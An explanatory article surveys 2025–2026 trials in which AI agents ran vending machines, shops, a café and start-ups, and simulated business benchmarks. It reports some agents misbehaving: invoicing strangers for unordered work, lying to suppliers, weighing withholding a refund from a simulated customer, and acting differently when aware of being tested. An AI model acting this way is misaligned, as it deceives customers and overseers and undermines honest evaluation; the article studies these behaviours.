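# AI agents running businesses and raising money: what the experiments show

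## What an AI agent is given when it is put in charge of money

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that takes in text and writes what should come next. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions, such as sending an email, changing a price or paying a bill. Since February 2025, a few companies and research groups have put such agents in charge of money, telling them to run vending machines, a shop and a café, to start companies from nothing, and to raise funds for charity.

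Four organisations ran most of these trials. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, has run the most. Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs on a small shop in Anthropic's office. AI Digest hosts the AI Village, where the public can watch several agents work side by side. Bottleneck Labs gave agents computers and bank accounts in the summer of 2026.

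### How a model becomes an operator

A model on its own can only write text. To let it act, a developer connects it to software called a scaffold, which includes a set of tools. A tool is a command that the model invokes by writing its name and details in a fixed format. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the text, then the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper behind Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, used a basic loop of this kind.

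A day in that simulation begins with a notice of what customers bought and whether any email has arrived. The agent might then check its balance, read a supplier's reply, send an order and call the tool that ends the day. Every tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. If the model writes something without calling a tool, the scaffold sends a stock reminder: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." In one run the model got nothing done for about 1,300 messages because it kept writing that it would now move to the next day and never called the tool in the proper form.

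The scaffold also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month under the nickname Claudius, and includes an excerpt from its system prompt. Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Other prompts are much less detailed. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the prompt reads "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

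The model retains nothing about the business between turns, so the scaffold must resend any history it needs, such as yesterday's orders. The context window limits how much the scaffold can send. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first Vending-Bench sent the model the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, roughly 20,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled that space after 51 simulated days on average, after which the oldest text dropped out as new text came in. The successor test allows 69,000 tokens and trims the excess automatically, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of its design.

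The usual remedy is for the agent to save notes, such as a supplier's address or a cash forecast, outside the context window and look them up later. Vending-Bench let the agent keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that it could search by similarity of meaning. Notes only help if the agent rereads them, though, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never retrieved one.

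In a physical shop or café, the text an agent loses can be a past order or a rule. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona, which began on Google's Gemini. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had left the context window and that the agent was no longer taking them into account (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Luna, the agent in charge of the company's San Francisco store, lost track of a staff policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

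A full context window does not explain every lapse. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's window filled with the day its sales stopped, and found almost no correlation (0.167). When they varied the window size for one small model, larger windows produced worse results. Hanna Petersson's explanation of the napkins is plausible but remains a guess.

Running the loop also costs money for computing, called the inference cost, which adds up because the model rereads its retained history at every turn. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million. Inference cost around $2,800, while the agents spent about $360 on the businesses.

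### What the agent receives and what people keep

The agents are given small sums of money and generous equipment. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent named Saul took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. It had $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card, an email inbox and a Mac mini with administrator credentials. In the company's later trial, seven agents started without a product and had to think of something to sell. Each got $300, a computer, an email address and an account with Stripe, a service for taking card payments.

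Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, also left the business idea to the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, a browser, email, and the ability to start other agents as helpers. Andon Labs prohibited the agents from sending unsolicited sales messages or selling anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. It also required them to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours.

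An agent that runs a shop or café also gets leased premises. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the San Francisco store at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a company credit card. In Stockholm, Andon Labs found the premises, then handed over the lease and some starting capital, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

Some of what an agent receives is simulated. Claudius had an email tool that could not send messages to the outside world. Emails it wrote to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the model.

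People still do the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked Claudius's shelves for an hourly fee, and baristas make Mona's coffee. People also check what the agents do. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in company offices, describes staff who handled refunds themselves, reviewed outgoing email, and stopped at least one message from being sent.

Agents also run into websites that require a human user. In *Season 1 Recap*, an account of the AI Village's charity fundraiser, Tekofsky reports that Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot and that the Claude models refused to tick the "I am not a robot" box. When a similar check kept Saul out of a patients' forum, the agent emailed the forum's founder and asked him to post on its behalf, which he did. Sign-up forms require a date of birth, and services require someone to accept their terms. In Make Me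 a Million-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra declined to accept such terms for a business and filed 21 requests for human help, though the trial's rules, as Faisal gives them, allowed none.

Andon Labs arranged the café's lease, but Mona signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. People also decided to open the café and chose where to put it. Fortune (2026) reports Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that agents now run real businesses without a single human decision-maker, which may well be true of menus and prices but is not true of those two decisions.

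### One sale from request to delivery

When an employee messages Claudius on Slack to ask for a drink the shop does not stock, the agent must first judge whether the request is worth filling. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to bear it in mind. An agent can also make the opposite error and take a prank seriously. One agent in Andon Labs' safety report drafted an inquiry to MIT about licensing algorithms because a customer had pretended to have a million dollars to spend on them.

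Next the agent looks for a supplier and quotes a price. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it quoted prices for metal cubes before finding out what they cost, and so sold them at a loss. The agent then tells the customer where to send the money. For a time, Claudius gave out the details of a payment account it had made up, an error researchers call a hallucination.

To buy goods in Vending-Bench, the agent must place an order that names the products, the quantities, the delivery address and the account to charge. A complete order can still be foolish. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs that Mona bought for a café with no stove. With real money, the payment may also fail. Saul created a virtual card but could not retrieve its security code because the bank's system was broken. It tried a second card, found that its login had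 expired, signed in again under the wrong email address and reached an empty wallet. Only the wrong email address was clearly the model's mistake. Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not adequately tested the bank connection, so a report that an agent could not pay does not by itself show that the model was at fault.

Many of the simulated runs went wrong at delivery. The supplier's confirmation gives an expected arrival date. Models assumed the goods were there from the morning of that date, though they might arrive later in the day, and gave instructions to restock the machine, which failed because the products had not arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the models tended to conclude that something much worse had happened and acted on that belief.

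Finally, the customer asks where the drink is. If the order is no longer in the context window, or the agent does not check, the agent may confidently give a false answer. Andon Labs saw this occasionally and judged most cases unintentional.

### Three questions to keep apart

There are three separate questions about an agent in charge of money: whether it can do each task, whether it can combine the tasks into a profit, and whether it behaves acceptably while trying. An answer to one is poor evidence on the others, but in headlines about the trials, the three tend to get a single answer.

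Mona secured permits for outdoor seating, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The list of tasks it completed therefore doesn't show how well it ran the café. Profit depends on how such decisions fit together over weeks, and it is hard to tell from the final balance which decisions were at fault. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper that presents another simulated vending business, criticizes scoring by final outcome alone for this reason, and points to newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

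An agent's conduct needs to be examined separately from its profit because misconduct can increase profit. *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Andon Labs' co-founder (Petersson, 2026), gives the example of tax fraud. Whoever gets away with it keeps more money, so the fraud would raise a profit score. An agent can also use its tools competently and still behave badly. In the August 2026 trial, one agent reached its limit on outgoing email and began using Stripe, correctly as far as the tool was concerned, to invoice strangers for work they had never ordered.

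Andon Labs monitors incapacity and misconduct separately but concedes that deception can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. A false delivery date, for example, looks the same to the customer in each case.

### The main trials, 2025 to 2026

Two of the trials below extend earlier ones. Vending-Bench 2 lengthens the simulation to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase of the office shop used newer models, and according to The Decoder, it also added sites in New York and London.

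| Date | Trial and setting | Starting money | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vending-Bench: simulated vending machine | $500, simulated | Andon Labs |
| Spring 2025 | Project Vend, phase one: shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office | Not published | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| 2025 | AI Village: four agents raising money for charity | None reported | AI Digest |
| 2025 | Vending-Bench 2: simulated vending machine over one year | $500, simulated | Andon Labs |
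| December 2025 (published) | Project Vend, phase two: office shops in three cities | Not published | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| April 2026 | Andon Market: store in San Francisco | $100,000 | Andon Labs |
| April 2026 | Andon Café: café in Stockholm | $21,000 | Andon Labs |
| July 2026 | Saul: an existing iPhone app, 24 hours | $350 | Bottleneck Labs |
| August 2026 | Seven agents starting businesses, 72 hours | $300 each | Bottleneck Labs |
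| November–December 2026 | Make Me a Million-Bench: 15 new businesses, 77 hours | $1,000 each | Andon Labs |

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of radio stations and, with Anthropic, a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Simulated businesses have multiplied faster than real ones. *AutoVend* lists RetailBench, which simulates a supermarket; Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each simulate one online store; and E-Commerce Bench, in which up to four online stores share a warehouse.

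Andon Labs was involved in seven of the ten trials in the table. It ran the latest on Pion, its own platform for autonomous companies, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Both companies have published many unflattering results about the agents, which makes their reports more credible. Still, outsiders have repeated very little of this work.

### Why researchers run them

Vending-Bench was originally meant to test how long an agent stays coherent. By early 2025, models did well on short, difficult problems but had not become the digital colleagues many people expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that they lacked coherence over long periods. Backlund and Petersson chose a vending machine because each task in running one is easy. If an agent can place one order and set one price but fails after three months of doing so, the difficulty of the tasks cannot be the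 reason. The tests are long by the standards of the field. On a slide, Petersson (2026) lists Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer, though he says he has not surveyed every test.

A second reason is economic. Anthropic argues that the usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without help, and that an agent doesn't have to be perfect for firms to adopt it, only competitive with a person's work at a lower cost in some cases. A shop the size of a refrigerator is a cheap way to see when agents reach that point. With the café, Andon Labs also wants to see what ethical problems appear when software employs people, before the practice becomes common.

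Petersson says that Vending-Bench was not built to provoke bad behaviour, and that the team became interested in misconduct when Claude Opus 4.6, without being asked, began doing things in the simulation that he regarded as illegal. Andon Labs now designs tests to see whether agents misbehave when they have ordinary business incentives and no instruction to cheat, so that it can find problems before such agents are widely used. Many scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control also involve its ability to acquire money. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that developers who train their models to score well on Vending-Bench may strengthen the ability it is meant to measure.

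These aims call for different kinds of trial. Researchers can run a simulation many times to see whether a behaviour is a habit or an accident, but the model may recognise that it is in a test. Petersson describes an agent that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. A real café has real customers, but nobody can rerun its first month with a different model in charge.

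## Testing the agent in a simulated business

Several groups have built simulated businesses in which software simulates the customers and suppliers and every model starts under the same conditions. A simulated year of running a vending machine is fairly cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the computing cost at $104 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

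### The first Vending-Bench

The February 2025 version is out of date, but later simulations borrowed its design. The agent had $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and it had to pay a fee of $2 a day. It used a search engine to find wholesalers and emailed them. The wholesalers were real companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their replies, using facts about each company from the web. The goods reached a storeroom a few days after the agent ordered them. A second model, called a sub-agent, stood in for the person who fills the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. The agent had to tell it what to do in ordinary language.

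The simulation used a formula to calculate how much customers bought. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and added random noise. Sales were higher on a sunny weekend in June than on a wet Monday in February, and an attentive agent could notice the pattern in its sales records.

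Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for at most 2,000 messages per run. The score was net worth, meaning cash in the bank, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task spent five hours on it through a chat window.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, compared with $844 for the person. The other seven models averaged less than $600. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Only three of Sonnet's five runs ended with more than the starting $500, and its worst ended with $476 and no sales. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days.

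A single person is a weak baseline. Backlund and Petersson argue that people's results would vary much less than the models', and their participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely no matter how often the task was repeated. That is plausible, but it is one person's opinion of their own reliability. The participant also missed things that Sonnet found, such as the better sales on certain days. The result supports only the claim that by early 2025 the best model could beat a beginner on average, but could also fail in ways the beginner did not.

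The score counted unsold stock as well as cash, which made some of the successful runs look better than they were. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, even though it had stock in the storeroom, so a good part of its net worth was unsold drinks and snacks.

### How a misread delivery ended a business

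Most of the failures began with a misread delivery date, but what the models did next varied a great deal.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent tried to restock before the delivery came and got an error. It also misremembered the rules, writing that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the fee, the agent reported a cybercrime to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left. From then on, it refused each time it was reminded to continue.

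Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadlines from 30 days to one second and raising the amount it demanded over a $272.50 order to $30,926.50. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure and stopped working, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old email, noticed the date, and worked out that the goods had come after its attempt to restock. It then made some sales, though such recoveries were rare.

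Full context windows do not explain these collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before its window filled. One wrong conclusion that the agent never rechecked seems to have done more damage than text lost from the window.

Financial pressure was not the cause either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales did not improve, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run before day 100.

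### A year of Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs rebuilt the test after running real machines, and companies and newspapers usually mean the newer version when they quote a vending-machine score. The system prompt names the agent Charles Paxton and puts it in charge of a machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs describes the rules as follows.

The agent starts with $500 and owes $2 a day. It searches the internet for suppliers, emails them, bargains over prices and places orders. Suppliers deliver to a storage site, and the agent uses its tools to move the goods to the machine. Card payments reach its account within a day, but it has to collect cash from the machine. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather, much as before.

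The agent faces new dangers. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one thing and deliver another. Honest suppliers still try to get as much as they can. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. To cope, the agent has better tools for notes and reminders than its predecessors had.

The run lasts one simulated year unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that never bought or sold anything would run out of money after 250 days, and its run would end about eleven days later. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs normally runs each model five times and averages the final bank balance. Unsold stock no longer counts toward the score, and the prompt includes this rule.

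On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the standings with an average of $15,514.70. The next day Andon Labs added three models, having run each six times, and GPT-6 Sol took second place. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed both, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model (selected) | Average final balance | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
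| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | September 2026 |

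Small differences in this table mean little. Andon Labs reports margins of about ±$2,100 for Claude Opus 5 and ±$1,200 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between them could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

### How far the leader is from a good human strategy

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra's balance is 25% of that, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 26%. Epoch AI, which reports the estimate beside the scores, concludes that the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the $63,000 is a calculation of what a good strategy could earn, not what a person earned by playing through the year.

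Andon Labs has also fitted a straight line to the balances of the record-setting models by release date, and it rises by $822 a month. The remaining gap from GPT-6 Astra's balance is about $47,500, which would take a little under five years to close at that rate.

That number is less reliable than the calculation makes it seem. The line accounts for 95% of the variation among past record-setters, but the records come in jumps. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by more than $4,300, which is over five months of progress at the fitted rate. The slope also depends on which developers' models are included. Andon Labs' fit for Chinese models rises by $1,047 a month, and at that rate the same gap would close about a year sooner.

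The bigger problem is assuming that scores will rise in a straight line. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its average on the leaderboard is $8,018, so the best score nearly doubled in the seven months to September. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach $63,000 in a little over a year. But two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and growth could slow down, because one machine has a limited number of slots and passers-by, and no supplier will sell below cost forever. A model might match the estimate as early as next year, or not for a long time.

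### What separates strong runs from weak ones

Andon Labs finds that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also tend to get good deals, either by bargaining persistently or by continuing to look for a better supplier.

The 2025 models did not work steadily. All of them used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, and o3-mini spent long stretches only waiting for the next morning. But the best Sonnet run kept the same routine throughout. It checked its balance every day, worked out how fast each product was selling, and ordered more when stocks ran down.

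The price of supplies matters because it directly affects the profit on each sale. Suppose a drink sells for $2 and a good buyer pays $1 for it. An agent that pays $1.40 earns 60 cents on each can instead of a dollar, so it has to sell two thirds more cans to make the same profit. Andon Labs caught GPT-6 Sol lying to suppliers while bargaining, although GPT-6 Astra, which scored higher, never did.

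A newer model doesn't always run a business better. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Claude Opus 5. It also cost $476 a run, more than four times as much as GPT-6 Sol, which made 50% more than Opus 5.5.

### A model that recognised the test

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, with $9,628.48, reportedly because it had realised it was taking a test. 新智元 takes this from Andon Labs' own post about the run.

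Andon Labs wrote that Fable 5.2 knew it was in an evaluation and had read the paper about it. The model correctly recalled that the paper gave every product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which GPT-4o generated in the first Vending-Bench. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customer complaints as test questions, and it suspected that the companies it dealt with were fake. These suspicions were partly correct, since Vending-Bench 2 does include cheating suppliers, sudden closures and demands for refunds. The evaluation was also easy to infer from the system prompt, where the agent is told that its performance "will be evaluated after a year".

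Fable 5.2's suspicion may have cost it money. It placed only small orders, as an agent that expects a trap might well do, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. It bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things, which suspicion does not obviously explain. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks.

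The ranking also makes the run look worse than it was. Fable 5.2 earned almost 80% more than Fable 5.1, and its balance would have placed it fourth on the list of 23 September. Andon Labs reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that an earlier model in the family, Claude Fable 5, also recognised that it was in a simulation. That model underperformed too, but two models from one family are not enough to show that recognising the test lowered their results.

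To find out, someone would have to run the same model with and without the suspicion that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind on a different task. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one extra line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one changed line on one kind of task. Still, it indicates that Fable 5.2 acts differently when it has been told about a test. Being told made the model look more honest in this experiment, whereas recognising a test may have made it look like a worse trader in the vending machine simulation.

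*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5, the model's internal states showed that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about in which direction those choices shifted, or by how much. Similarly, if a model behaves differently in a vending-machine test, its score alone does not show whether it would be a bolder or a less scrupulous buyer in a real shop.

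### Five other simulated businesses

Vending-Bench 2 is one company's test of one simple trade. Five other simulations, all from 2026, put agents in charge of more complicated businesses.

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs a fictional software company that sells subscriptions and starts with no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large clients, and it can write its own programs to analyse the company's records. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a simulated start-up that earns its income from contract work, and it chooses which jobs to accept and which employees to assign to them.

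The other three simulate shops. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store that holds no stock and buys each item from a supplier after a customer orders it. Its data cover 98,843 real products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. *RetailBench* (2026) models a supermarket whose goods age on the shelves. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent run up to four online stores at once and bargain with 576 suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent.

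| Simulation | Start and length | Best result | How the other models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million, 500 days | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | 3 of 16 models beat the starting sum in their best run |
| YC-Bench | $200,000, one year | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average of three runs) | 5 of 12 models made a profit on average |
| MerchantBench | 3,000 yuan including a deposit, 365 days | 59,460 yuan (Qwen3.7-Max, average of three runs) | All 16 setups made money on average |
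| RetailBench | 180 days | Well behind an ideal policy | Only a few of 7 models lasted the 180 days |
| E-Commerce Bench | 100,000 yuan, 365 days | 1,431,425 yuan (GPT-5.6 Sol, average of five runs) | 4 of 18 models went bankrupt in some runs |

In both versions of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs uses a language model to play the supplier. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier may reward an agent for promises no real company would accept. Fan and colleagues add that its answers change from run to run, so part of any difference between two agents is noise. E-Commerce Bench therefore uses fixed rules to set every price and decide whether the supplier accepts an offer, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This makes results easier to repeat, but it also makes the supplier more predictable, and real suppliers do sometimes give in to a good story.

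The simulations also differ in how soon an agent learns of a mistake. A bad price at a vending machine shows up in the next day's sales. In MerchantBench, an order reduces the store's cash at once, but a refund, a fine or an angry review may arrive weeks after the agent chose the product, and the agent has to connect the two. In CEO-Bench, the agent never sees how satisfied its customers are and must infer it from cancellations, support requests and social media posts.

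### What the agents are measured against

Each team chose its own human baseline or simple rule for comparison, so whether an agent falls below it depends a lot on that choice.

In CEO-Bench, no model ended with as much money as a simple program that uses no language model. The program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its capacity to recent use. It ended with $15.76 million. Claude Fable 5's best run reached 80% of that, GPT-5.6 Sol's 72% and Claude Opus 4.8's 15%. Chen and colleagues found the program by searching through many versions and keeping the best one, an advantage the agents didn't have. The comparison therefore shows that a steady, simple plan could have earned more than any agent did, but not that a manager with a rule of thumb would have found that plan at the first attempt.

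MerchantBench also compares agents with a rule, but gets the opposite result. The rule removes listings that are inactive or whose supplier has run into trouble, and fills the empty places from the daily market report. It made 24,480 yuan, and ten of the sixteen combinations of model and scaffold made more. Nobody had tuned this rule the way Chen and colleagues tuned theirs.

RetailBench compares agents with an oracle, a policy that has access to information the agents cannot see. The agents are certain to fall somewhat short of it because, like any shopkeeper, they don't know tomorrow's demand.

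MerchantBench offers the most useful comparison between agents and people. Three participants with no experience of online selling ran the same store as the agents and averaged 217,610 yuan. The best setup, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in a scaffold called Hermes, averaged 27.3% of that. Three people is a small sample, but the first Vending-Bench tested only one, and the $63,000 is what a hypothetical person would earn.

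The human operators won by selling far more, with 9,442 orders to Qwen3.7-Max's 1,929 from about the same number of listings. They kept less of their sales as profit, 35% against the model's 47%, and paid more in fines than any of the agents. Shi and colleagues also recorded how often each operator acted. Qwen3.7-Max used a tool in 22% of its scheduled turns in its quietest month, while the people never skipped a turn.

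Activity alone does not close the gap, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a plainer scaffold, was active in almost every turn and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with the people's 8,311, but it ended with 40,890 yuan, less than a fifth of their average. It handled 996 orders at a margin of 51%. It seems to have picked a few profitable products and never found the ones that would sell in volume.

All these results are already becoming outdated. The newest models in CEO-Bench, MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench are from the generation of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra has since earned 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, and a newer model may well have passed the CEO-Bench rule by now.

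### Where the simulations agree

One successful run is weak evidence in any simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench ended with $11.3 million, but its other two went bankrupt around day 190. Qwen3.7-Max had the highest average in MerchantBench, but its results varied by 55% around that average. Judging a claim that an agent made a fortune therefore requires knowing how many attempts there were and how the others ended. This is especially important for CEO-Bench because its headline figures are best runs.

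Survival is also a poor sign of ability. Three models in CEO-Bench never went bankrupt, but all finished with less than the $1 million they started with. The best of them had $365,346 left. Claude Opus 4.7 likewise settled early into cutting costs and waiting, and its best run ended with $70,620. The successful agents took more risks and watched them more closely. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. It's hard to tell from this whether targeting customers made agents succeed, or whether agents that already understood their customers were the ones able to target them.

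The agents' most consistent weakness is learning from experience. About a third of the clients in YC-Bench are bad ones. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a job, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid, but in two thirds of the runs it never did. Half of the models took jobs from bad clients more often than if they had picked at random, and He and colleagues trace 47% of the bankruptcies to this failure.

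E-Commerce Bench is a gentler version of the same test. An agent that repeatedly buys the same item from the same honest supplier should get better prices over time. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 such repeat purchases and found no clear sign of better prices for 16 of the 18 models. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the team that built the test, improved most over the year.

Use of the scratchpad for notes was the strongest predictor of success in YC-Bench, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries in the first Vending-Bench but didn't read them. The difference may lie in the scaffold, because YC-Bench inserts the notes into the prompt at every turn, so the model always sees them. But this also repeats any mistaken note at every turn. A summary published with *MerchantBench* lists this problem among the main failures, alongside agents that gradually stop acting or ignore feedback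 that arrives late.

The scaffold matters in other ways too. Averaged over eight models, final assets in MerchantBench were 53% higher with Hermes, a scaffold that adds planning, memory and the ability to run code, than with the plainer scaffold. Hermes nearly tripled final assets for Qwen3.7-Max but slightly reduced them for Kimi K2.6. In CEO-Bench, however, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less inside Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own coding tools, than in the bare scaffold Chen and colleagues had written. The models acted much less often in the coding tools, perhaps because the built-in instructions are meant for software work.

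Models rank differently across the simulations. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third on Vending-Bench 2 in September but ended far below its starting cash in CEO-Bench. In E-Commerce Bench, it was the best of 18 models at bargaining and at avoiding fraud, but its profits were middling. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money there and ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud. An owner who expects to deal with unknown suppliers could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.7, even though it earned less.

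## Stocking and pricing a small shop

Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, began as a copy of the Vending-Bench simulation with real sales. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview from June 2026, Axel Backlund of Andon Labs recalls that the first version reused almost all of the simulation's code. His co-founder Lukas Petersson says building it took about three days. They expected the agent to study its sales figures, keep the snacks that sold well and try new ones. They had not designed the shop to take orders, but Anthropic's employees could message the agent on Slack, and they soon asked it for things that vending machines don't usually stock.

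### The shop and its instructions

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with some baskets stacked on top and an iPad where customers checked out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025 under the name Claudius. Under the system prompt, Claudius had to make a profit and avoid ordering far more than the shop could hold, which was about ten items per slot and about 30 of each product in the storeroom. Andon Labs charged for restocking but would answer questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more than snacks and drinks, which later led to its largest loss.

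Claudius could search the web, write emails, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices on the iPad. It did not hold the money itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Backlund explains that customers' payments appeared in an account that existed only in Andon Labs' database. Claudius chose what to buy, and staff looked at large purchases but rarely blocked them.

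### Finding suppliers and keeping stock

Claudius did best at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. Another employee's half-joking request for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, led to a run of similar orders, and Claudius began to sell what it called "specialty metal items". After someone suggested taking pre-orders for unusual goods, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service.

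Anthropic counts these changes in the agent's favour. Petersson told Latent Space that he had wanted the agent to act like an entrepreneur, who would note a request and perhaps stock the item if five other people wanted it too. Claudius did adapt to its customers, but it behaved more like an assistant and set about getting whatever they asked for, so in practice they chose the range.

Claudius noticed when products ran low and ordered more, but its selection was not always sensible. In his New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus describes finding Japanese cider and a mouldering bag of russet potatoes in the refrigerator on his first visit, in May 2025.

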